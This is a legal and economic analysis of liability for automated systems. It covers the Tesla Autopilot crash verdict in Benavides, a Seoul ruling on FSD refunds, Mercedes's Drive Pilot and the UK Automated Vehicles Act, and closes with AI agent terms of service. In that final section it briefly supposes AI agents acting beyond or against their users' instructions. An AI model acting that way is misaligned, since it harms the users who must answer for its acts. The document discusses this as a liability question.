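Judge Beth Bloom, who sits on the federal trial court for southern Florida, set out the facts before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. He had switched on Autopilot, which steered within the lane and controlled the car's speed. On that kind of road, its cruise control was limited to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

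The road ended at a T-junction. The car passed a stop sign without braking and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing near it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later acknowledged that the signs were visible and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign.

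McGee missed the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe while he was reaching down. The car's computer detected all of them, but it sounded no alarm and never applied the emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds and some 150 feet before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. The two sides never agreed on whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the automatic braking.

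According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over its handling of crash data. Tesla had denied to the plaintiffs that the data existed, but an independent researcher was able to recover it. The violations were "willful" and "deliberate".

### Tesla's defence and the plaintiffs' claims

Tesla asked Bloom to end the case without a trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs did not dispute that the operator of a Level 2 car is responsible for what the car does, or that McGee had failed in that role. Their experts conceded that drivers also use phones in ordinary cars and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

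The override was the strongest fact in Tesla's favor. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that any other car would also have kept moving, because McGee "was telling it to 'go'." On this account, McGee was driving the car in the ordinary sense and doing it badly. But he had taken over only the speed, and the software was still steering, which let him look for his phone at 62 mph without leaving the lane.

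The plaintiffs, Angulo and a representative of Benavides Leon's estate, argued that a crash can have several causes and that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering feature, to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could also turn it on on other roads, such as Card Sound Road. The system checked for attention only through the driver's hands on the wheel, and the car did nothing about obstacles it had detected. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

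Bloom let a jury decide the design and warning claims. She dismissed a claim that McGee's car was badly manufactured. She also dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim, because the injured couple had never relied on anything Tesla said. Under Florida law a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a use the maker could foresee, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Neither test depends on who was legally the driver, so classifying the system as Level 2 couldn't by itself defeat the design claim.

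On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether everyone knows that Autopilot can't be relied on to prevent a collision, and she found that reasonable people could disagree about that. McGee testified that he thought of the software as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can accept responsibility for the car and still be badly wrong about what it will do when he looks away.

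The messages on the car's screen didn't correct that belief. They told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what might happen if he didn't, and Bloom considered them closer to instructions than to warnings. The owner's manual mentioned serious injury and death, but McGee never read it. In Florida, failing to read a warning usually defeats a claim about warnings. It didn't here because Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and one of the plaintiffs' experts, testified that the manual was hard to reach on the touchscreen, and a jury could hold Tesla responsible for that.

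The plaintiffs also pointed to a Tesla commercial from before McGee bought the car, in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The commercial is evidence that Tesla overstated the car's autonomy, and the plaintiffs used it that way. The car did need a driver, so the line was not an admission that the driver's role was a formality. Tesla had staged parts of the film, and one of its cars crashed during production. Two days before McGee's crash, Elon Musk also predicted that within about a year human intervention would make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he said that Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy.

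### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33%, or $42.57 million. The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share, but Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled.

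The jury then ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. That brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. The $329 million in Law360's early headlines is the full $129 million plus the $200 million.

Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded". If that means the whole $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the jury's punitive award is within it. If it means only Tesla's share, the limit is $127.71 million. Tesla supports the second reading with the example of a defendant who was 1% responsible for $300,000 of harm. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation, but under the first reading could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in this case.

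| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays | As a share of the $129M harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57M | $200M | $242.57M | 188% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.57M | $127.71M | $170.28M | 132% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57M | $42.57M | $85.14M | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $42.57M | $0 | $42.57M | 33% |

The percentages in the last column affect whether a maker adds safeguards. In the earlier example, a $20 safeguard prevents $25 of harm, so the developer adds it only if the developer bears more than 80% of the harm. Without punitive damages, Tesla's 33% share would be far too small, and even a one-to-one punitive award would leave it below 80%. The first two rows exceed 100%, which could push a maker to overspend on safety or withdraw a useful feature. Tesla raises this objection, warning that manufacturers will abandon safety enhancements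 for fear of large punishments.

That objection is weaker if most crashes never lead to such an award. If one in three comparable crashes ended like Benavides and the other two cost Tesla nothing, Tesla would pay on average for about 63% of the harm under the present judgment and 44% under the three-to-one cap. Both shares are too low to make the safeguard worth its cost to Tesla.

According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Leaving aside legal costs, Tesla gains from that refusal only if the courts bring the total below $60 million. Removing the punitive damages or overturning the finding of liability would do that. So would granting Tesla's fallback request after the trial, which was to reduce its compensatory share to $23 million and cut the punitive damages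 to the same amount, for a total of $46 million.

### The appeal and Florida's failed bill

Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia.

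On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. Business groups filed in support of Tesla on the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which leads one coalition, objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". It lists the appeal as pending. NetChoice, a member of the coalition, complains that the award holds a 2019 car to current standards. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the group's lawyer argues that a $200 million punishment has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

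Tesla's complaint about standards is strong for the alleged failure to avoid the crash and weak for the alleged failure to restrict the system to suitable roads. Tesla says that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. But the plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended such limits to six carmakers, including Tesla, in 2017. Tesla replies that no car of the time had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, and that under SAE guidance the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use the system. Tesla also argues that it is owed a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence, so the plaintiffs could lose their verdict over the crash-avoidance theory alone.

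Florida requires a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" for punitive damages in a case about a car's design. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a state appeals court ruled in February 2025 that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages. The judges found that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. They would not punish Tesla for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist", so the company's modest description of Autopilot protected it in this case.

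Bloom declined to follow *Banner*. She noted that the state court had ruled at an earlier stage, apparently without evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla argues that the records in the two cases are materially identical and that a federal court applying Florida law must reach the same result. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, Tesla will owe only the amount in the last row of the table.

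Florida Senate Bill 1616, filed by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but legislators can file it again. A law of this kind could protect a maker regardless of how it described its system. According to Electrek, state disclosures show that a lobbying firm recently began working for Tesla specifically on liability for driver assistance.

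### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Tesla has also won by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. In Benavides the people hurt were bystanders, who had not chosen the car or agreed to supervise it. The same law school's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's "blame the driver" approach may no longer persuade juries. One loss may not be enough to support that conclusion, given how much the two cases differ.

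Few such cases reach a jury. Between the Miami verdict and February 2026, Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026 it faced a new suit over a Model X that allegedly veered into oncoming traffic and killed a family of four. The settlements suggest that Tesla fears juries more than it did when it refused the $60 million offer, though companies also settle cases they expect to win, to avoid cost and publicity. A settlement leaves no finding about who was at fault.

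### The Seoul ruling

In South Korea, the Seoul Central District Court on 29 October 2026 rejected refund claims by Tesla owners who had bought the FSD package between 2019 and 2022. Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*, counts 88 owners, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *买了FSD却不能用，韩国89名车主起诉特斯拉遭法院驳回* (2026), counts 89 and reports that each claimed up to 9 million won.

The court held that the package had never promised a car that drives itself without human involvement, rejecting the owners' reading of it as Level 5, which means driving everywhere without a person. It found that Tesla owed them only what was technically feasible and legally permitted. It ruled that the delay was not a breach of contract, because the buyers should have known that some features could take a long time. Tesla had already delivered part of the package.

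The owners' lawyer, Hwang Yoon Koo, objected that the software can't work properly on these cars without new cameras and other hardware. He also argued that a seller who fails to get regulatory approval shouldn't pass the consequences to customers. A Tesla executive in Korea told legislators that only about 45,000 of the country's 230,000 Teslas can run FSD, because cars built in China need government permission that U.S.-built cars don't.

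The Seoul ruling is in tension with the California DMV's finding that the name "Full Self-Driving" was false advertising. The court and the DMV both accepted that the car needs a driver, but they disagreed about how much a buyer may infer from the name. The owners' mistake about what the software would do counted against them in Seoul because the court read the contract as promising less than they expected. McGee's mistake helped the plaintiffs in Benavides, because product liability law holds a company responsible for errors that it could foresee its customers making. Tesla can therefore defeat an owner's refund claim by showing that it promised only a supervised car, and still owe money to a stranger whom that owner hits.

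### Whether drivers can supervise as the label assumes

Cars are labeled Level 2 on the assumption that a person can watch the software drive, notice its errors and step in. McGee had eleven seconds, which was ample time to see the stop sign and brake, whereas in the red-light incidents described earlier a car may give the driver no warning. He failed to step in because he wasn't paying attention, and Tesla had data about his attention.

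When McGee ignored Autopilot's warnings for long enough, the software locked him out, which the court documents call a "strikeout". This happened 23 times in the three months he owned the car, and many of the strikeouts came less than ten minutes apart. Often he pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla recorded the misuse but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

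Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three lockouts. Cummings thought changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee before the crash. Tesla argues that McGee was an outlier. It says that none of the other accidents raised at trial involved a driver pressing the accelerator while looking away, and that it introduced the lockouts in 2016 to keep drivers attentive. McGee was an unusually bad supervisor, but that makes it harder to excuse a lockout he could cancel by stopping for a moment, because the drivers most likely to trigger a lockout are those who most need it to work.

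The best evidence about other drivers comes from the federal car-safety regulator, which examined Autopilot crashes over several years. It found that the drivers were "not sufficiently engaged" and that crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all occurred across every version of Tesla's hardware. It blamed a mismatch between software that did much of the driving and weak monitoring of the driver. But a study of crashes leaves out drivers who noticed a problem and corrected it, so it can't show how common inattention is. Tesla issued a recall in response, and the regulator later listed 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. That count doesn't show whether the remedy helped, because it doesn't account for miles driven.

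Tesla also commissioned a survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. That is well below the one-third whom Tesla's polling expert found at least partly confused in the DMV case, but the two surveys measured different things. The German figure probably understates the problem in Benavides. McGee knew that his car was not self-driving, so he would have been among the 93% who answered correctly, but he wrongly thought it would avoid a crash if he looked away.

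None of this proves that Autopilot made McGee less attentive than he would have been in an ordinary car. Cummings believed that it had, but conceded that she knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers look away or reach for dropped objects more often than others, and that she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses people. A convincing test would compare the same drivers on similar roads with the system on and off. The jury had expert opinion, the regulator's findings and McGee's record. That was legally enough because the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause.

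After the verdict, Cummings told a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla had dodged responsibility because "the driver was the scapegoat". McGee only partly fits that description, or Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because he had real control and could have prevented the crash by looking up. The jury's decision to split fault between him and Tesla reflects this better than Tesla's claim that he was the sole cause.

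The $200 million in punitive damages is harder to read as a judgment on supervised driving. Cummings attributed them to Tesla's handling of the crash data, which she called a cover-up. Tesla denies any cover-up and considers the evidence of one unfairly prejudicial, but it also believes that the dispute inflamed the jury. If Cummings and Tesla are right about the jury, part of the award punished Tesla for its conduct after the crash, and a maker with a similar system that handled its crash data better might have paid much less.

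## Mercedes and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

Tesla classifies its software so that the person at the wheel remains the driver. Mercedes-Benz did the opposite with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. While it was on, the person at the wheel could legally read a book or watch television. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further. Under the Act, a minister decides whether a car counts as self-driving, and if it does, the person inside is not to blame for most of what the car does on the road.

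### What Drive Pilot could do

Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot in Germany, California and Nevada. German law has allowed Level 3 cars since June 2017 if the driver can take back the wheel when asked and uses the system only in the conditions the manufacturer specifies. According to InsideEVs, the American version worked only on certain stretches of highway, at up to 40 mph, by day, in good weather and where the car could read the lane markings. EVMagz reports that it also needed another vehicle to follow, and that drivers had ten seconds to take over when asked. The California DMV did not allow it in construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog, and owners had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it.

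The maker of a Level 2 system can release software that handles most situations on most roads, because it relies on the driver to handle the rest. The maker of a Level 3 system has to be confident that, while nobody is watching the road, the car will either handle a situation or prompt the driver to take over in time, so it has good reason to restrict where the system runs. The SAE levels therefore don't rank cars by how much driving they can do. Tesla's FSD can drive across a city but is Level 2, while Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which followed slow traffic on a highway, was Level 3.

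### What Mercedes promised about liability

In March 2022 the magazine Road & Track reported that Mercedes would accept "full legal responsibility for the vehicle whenever Drive Pilot is active". Quick's *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system* described this as liability for any accident with the system on, whether or not the driver was paying attention. Hope's *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (2022) reported a narrower promise, that Mercedes would accept the blame for accidents caused by a fault in the system.

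The two versions would lead to different results in many crashes. Suppose Drive Pilot is following a van in a traffic jam when a motorcyclist cuts between them, and the car brakes as designed but hits him. Mercedes pays under the broad version, while under the narrow one the motorcyclist has to show that the system was faulty. A promise limited to faults adds little to product liability law, under which Mercedes would be liable for a defective system anyway. Lawyers writing in the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2022) called the commitment "practically illusory" in its effect on US consumers.

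Mercedes's own account, last updated in May 2024, is more cautious than either version. Mercedes says that liability "depends on the individual case". A driver who causes an accident by failing to take due care is liable together with the vehicle's keeper, and the manufacturer may be liable for a product defect. Mercedes adds that the same rules apply to conventional cars. It is describing the law in countries such as Germany and makes no separate promise to American buyers.

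Drive Pilot still moved some responsibility off the driver, because it changed what counted as careless. A driver who hit the car in front while reading a book would plainly be negligent in a Level 2 car, but with Drive Pilot on, the law allowed him to read. However, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) notes that German law expects the user of such a system to respond to "obvious circumstances" even without a prompt from the car. A driver engrossed in a film could therefore be blamed for missing something, even though the law had let him stop watching the road.

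### Why Mercedes stopped offering it

In early 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the facelifted S-Class, Mercedes's flagship saloon, would come without Drive Pilot. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* confirms that the revised car no longer offers Level 3. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* describes the decision as a pause. Mercedes is instead promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls "Level 2++", a grade that doesn't exist on the SAE scale. The new system covers far more roads, including city streets, but the driver has to supervise it. Mercedes plans to introduce the city-driving version in Germany from the end of 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*.

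Handelsblatt, as cited by EVMagz, explained that Drive Pilot was too expensive and complex for the limited demand. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes cited the system's value to customers and the regulatory environment in the United States, where it would have needed to certify a Level 3 system state by state. American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a feature useful mainly in traffic jams. Supply was also a problem, because Drive Pilot relied partly on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and Mercedes had ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar after Luminar failed to meet the terms.

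Other carmakers came to similar conclusions. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series because demand is too low to make it profitable, and that Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, citing cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited consumer interest.

None of these companies gave liability as a reason, although a company worried about it might not say so. Rough arithmetic suggests that liability was not decisive. If, to use invented figures, an owner used Drive Pilot for 1,500 miles a year and crashes caused 10 cents of harm a mile, paying for all of it would cost Mercedes $150 a year, against a subscription of $2,500. A single judgment like the one in Benavides would equal about 97,000 yearly subscriptions, but that judgment was against the maker of a Level 2 system, so moving down a level would not have removed the risk.

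Liability could matter more for the replacement. At the same invented rate, a system that drove 12,000 miles a year would cause $1,200 of harm a year, and Mercedes would have a stronger reason to leave liability with the driver. There is no evidence that this influenced the label. Mercedes also has a good technical reason to ask for supervision, because a car that attempts city junctions meets many more situations that it might get wrong.

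### The British self-driving test

Carmakers choose their own SAE levels. The New York Times, quoted in InsideHook's *One Automaker Is Finally Accepting Responsibility for Its Semi-Autonomous Cars*, calls this a "loophole" that lets them avoid liability. Under the British Act, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle meets both parts of a "self-driving test".

- **Intention:** someone has designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously.
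- **Capability:** the vehicle can do so, using that feature, safely and legally.

A vehicle travels "autonomously" when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The minister judges these criteria for particular places and conditions, so a car could meet them on motorways but not in towns.

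California's clause on autonomous vehicles does not specify how often a system may fail and still be "capable". In Britain, the minister must consider a published statement of safety principles when deciding this, and Parliament has to approve the statement. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

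The test comes largely from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which consulted three times and received 404 written responses. They accepted that automation is technically a continuum, and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. But they wanted a sharp legal line because "humans either pay attention or they do not". They argued that because passive monitoring is so hard, the law shouldn't make unrealistic demands on someone whose mind has wandered.

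They also separated approval from authorisation. Approval covers technical standards and lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle, but the person in the driving seat is still the driver. Only authorisation changes that person's legal status. One reason for the separation is that international bodies set many of the technical standards, while each country decides what its traffic law expects of a driver.

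### Who answers for an authorised car

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. It can be the carmaker, the software developer or a partnership of the two, and it must be reputable, competent and financially sound. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Commissions wanted the regulator to find out from the company why the infraction had happened and then choose a sanction, rather than impose automatic penalties such as the £130 fine that a human driver would get for stopping in a box junction.

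The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. They commit no offence arising from the way the car is driven, but remain the driver for other legal purposes.

| Event | Ordinary or assisted car | Authorised car driving itself |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs a red light | The driver commits an offence | The user-in-charge does not; the regulator deals with the company |
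| The car injures a pedestrian | The victim usually has to prove that someone was at fault | The car's insurer pays without proof of fault |
| The person in the driving seat is drunk | Offence | Offence |
| Nobody pays a road toll | The driver is liable | The user-in-charge is liable |
| The person leaves the car parked illegally | The driver is liable | The user-in-charge is liable |

The immunity also covers the moments after a handover. In the Commissions' example, a car drives itself the wrong way into a one-way street, and the person takes over but can't avoid a collision. That person is not guilty unless their own driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

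The most important limit on the immunity is the "transition demand", the car's demand that the person take over. The demand has to be noticeable to anyone who may legally use the car, including people with disabilities, and has to leave enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. Once the time runs out, the user-in-charge is liable for any offence that results even though the car does what its authorisation requires. If the car breaches those requirements, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity.

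The Commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need to respond to a transition demand, but noted reviews suggesting that ten seconds, the time Mercedes gave drivers in the United States, may be adequate. They rejected the German rule on obvious circumstances and the SAE standard's expectation that a Level 3 user will notice an evident failure such as a burst tyre. Even fully attentive drivers often can't recover from a burst tyre, and someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren. In Britain a car has to be safe enough even if its user responds only to a proper transition demand, which protects the user better than Drive Pilot's rules did in Germany.

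Users-in-charge also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work where it isn't authorised. Anyone who relies on the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. That proof will usually depend on the car's records, so the Commissions recommended requiring authorised cars to record where and when the feature was switched on and off. The fight over Tesla's crash data in Benavides shows how hard it can be to get such records when the manufacturer holds them.

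### How a maker can stay out of the regime

The Act's provisions on authorisation don't oblige a maker to apply. A company that sells a capable car as driver assistance can say that it never intended the car to travel without monitoring. The car then fails the intention part of the test, however well it drives. Its owner remains an ordinary driver who can be prosecuted if the car runs a red light, and there is no self-driving entity. The car's capability doesn't help the owner, because it is required for authorisation but doesn't trigger it.

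The Act leaves it to the minister to judge what the manufacturer intends, so he need not accept its own account, and engineering documents could contradict the sales brochure. But the question comes up only if someone seeks authorisation. The Commissions suggested that officials could make manufacturers state, when they apply for approval, whether a vehicle is intended to be self-driving. This would help identify vehicles that should go on to the authorisation stage, and it would put any denial on record.

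The case against forcing authorisation on an unwilling maker is strong. The scheme needs a company that accepts responsibility, maintains the software and can pay for a recall. Telling people they may look away from the road in a car whose maker insists on supervision could also get them killed.

One way the Act limits companies' ability to avoid responsibility by understating a car's autonomy is through its rules on cars with nobody at the controls. It will be an offence to use such a car on a public road unless it has a suitable authorised feature and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If an unlicensed car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company that wants to run driverless taxis therefore has to join the scheme, but a company that keeps a person in the driving seat, as Tesla does in California, does not.

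The other limit is on marketing. From 7 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), businesses may not use any of eight terms to promote unauthorised vehicles. The terms, listed in Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*, include "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself". An advertisement for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would appear to break the rule, since the Act makes no exception for a restricted term followed by a qualification. "Robotaxi", which Waymo wanted California to restrict, is not on the list.

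A separate offence covers any commercial communication likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Here the Act treats every unauthorised vehicle as incapable of this, so a maker can't defend a claim by proving it true. Both offences carry up to two years in prison, and directors who consented to the offence or let it happen through neglect are guilty too. Tesla's commercial about a person who was "only there for legal reasons" would be hard to run in Britain once this offence applies.

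These rules make it harder for a company to advertise a car's independence while its legal documents leave everything to the driver. They don't stop a company from understating the car's independence in both its advertising and its legal documents. The Department for Transport said it was concerned about terms that "oversell or mislead" (quoted by Pinsent Masons), and a maker without authorisation is safest describing its system as driver assistance. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Tesla has already renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe while it seeks approval in the EU and Britain. If the software needs a supervisor, the new name is more accurate.

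The Act thus relies on makers wanting to tell customers that they can look away from the road. The Commissions recognised this when they wrote that the law must give "a clear commercial advantage" to vehicles that are safe without monitoring. The withdrawals by Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis suggest that the advantage is small for a system that works only in a few conditions. It might be much larger for a car that could drive a whole commute, but its maker would also face more claims.

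### What is in force in late 2026

As of December 2026, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge, because the minister can't authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and those are still in draft. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, announced on 17 June that the government would put them to Parliament in 2027. The consultation closed on 9 September. The law firm CMS expects the whole scheme, including authorisation, to be running in the second half of 2027.

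Smaller parts of the Act came into force earlier. Since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software. Since May 2026 authorities have been able to grant permits for passenger services in automated vehicles, including trials meant to help develop them. A permit exempts a service from the usual taxi and bus laws, so it mainly benefits the operator. A company that carries passengers in supervised cars can instead follow the ordinary rules for hired cars.

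## Contract terms that make users responsible for AI agents

A British minister will decide whether a car counts as self-driving, but no official makes a similar decision about AI agents. The companies that sell agents, and the platforms and banks where agents operate, assign responsibility in terms that users accept when they sign up.

A contract can make users responsible for an AI agent without understating its autonomy. Tesla relied on describing its system as driver assistance to make the person at the wheel the driver. The social network X instead told its users, in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), that they are responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". With this wording, X acknowledges that the features act on their own. Other companies' clauses come closer to understating autonomy, because they assume supervision that a user may not be able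 to provide.

### The terms for eight products

OpenAI publishes its clauses in its *Service terms* (2026), and Anthropic publishes its clauses in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Loyal Agents, a project that studies the duties agents' providers accept toward users, surveyed the consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in April 2026. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* quotes the clause for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in March 2026. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* covers Docker and Splunk, which sell software to businesses. It quotes Docker's clause directly but mostly paraphrases Splunk's. PromptArmor sells alerts about such clauses, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming.

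| Product | Date of terms | What the user accepts | How the company describes the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots (personal agents) | 13 November 2026 | Responsibility for what dots do, share and buy; a duty to oversee them | "Proactive" assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities" |
| Anthropic's Claude | 8 October 2025 | Responsibility for "all Actions"; no warranty; a liability cap; an indemnity | Software that can "take actions on your behalf" |
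| X | 9 October 2026 | Responsibility for features that act autonomously | "Autonomous actions on your behalf" |
| Meta's Moltbook | March 2026 | Sole responsibility for an agent's "actions or omissions" | A network where AI agents post and interact |
| Google's Gemini | 22 May 2024 | Responsibility for the account; no warranty; a liability cap | Warns that Gemini can be inaccurate |
| xAI's Grok | 10 April 2026 | Use at the user's sole risk; no warranty; a liability cap | Not for "high-stakes automated decisions" |
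| Docker | Reported in 2026 | No claim against Docker for what an agent does; an indemnity | Agents whose actions may be unauthorised or unforeseeable |
| Splunk | Reported in 2026 | A duty to review and approve the agent's actions; an indemnity for failing to | "Agentic AI" with a person in the loop |

OpenAI's wording in the last column comes from its advertising. Most of the other wording comes from legal text, where companies have reason to be cautious, so the column probably makes the other products sound less autonomous than their advertisements do.

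### What each kind of clause does

The simplest clause treats an agent's acts as the user's own. Moltbook is the clearest example because it started with the opposite rule. Before Meta bought the site, it had five short rules, under which agents were responsible for what they posted and people were expected to monitor them. Days after the sale, new terms made users "solely responsible". This is more realistic about the agent, since nobody can collect money from one, but "solely" also excludes Meta and whoever built the agent from responsibility.

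A duty to monitor differs because it lets the company say that the user was at fault. OpenAI requires "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, limits and a review of what the agent does and writes. If a dot emails a client's private file to the wrong person, its owner is responsible for the email and has also broken her contract by not catching it. Anthropic tells users not to rely on any action "without independently confirming" its accuracy. That advice is sensible for answers but harder to apply to actions, which may be finished before anyone checks them.

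Warranty disclaimers and liability caps limit what the user can recover. Anthropic provides its service "as is", meaning it doesn't promise the software will work, and caps its total liability at $100 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. Google's cap is the greater of $200 and 12 months of fees. OpenAI's is the greater of $100 and 12 months of fees, according to *Limitation of Liability* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in terms. A user who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic and $240 from either of the others, even if the agent caused her a larger loss.

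Under an indemnity, the user promises to pay the company's losses. Anthropic's covers claims and legal fees that arise from the user's use of the service or from the service's actions, and it has no cap, although Anthropic's own liability is capped. Splunk's indemnity is narrower and appears to cover claims that arise when a customer misuses the software, configures it wrongly or skips the required human approval, while Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct.

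Docker's terms go furthest. They disclaim liability for anything an agent does, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", and require customers to defend Docker if a third party sues. This reverses the law on human agents, under which someone who hires an agent is not normally bound by acts beyond the authority she gave or appeared to give, and an agent who oversteps must compensate her for the loss.

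OpenAI's clause is less clear on this point. It makes users responsible for what dots do "on your behalf", and a user could argue that a dot that ignored her instructions was no longer acting on her behalf. Anthropic's definition of actions uses the same phrase, but Anthropic also warns that actions may not "operate as you intended", which makes the argument harder.

### How OpenAI advertises the agents that users must oversee

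OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. Its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes agents that can work toward a user's goals 24 hours a day, each with its own cloud computer and easy connections to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes the chief executive telling developers to delegate work as they would to a "high agency engineer or a chief of staff". In December, when OpenAI extended dots to cheaper subscriptions, it wrote in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that the agents "find ways to help before you ask".

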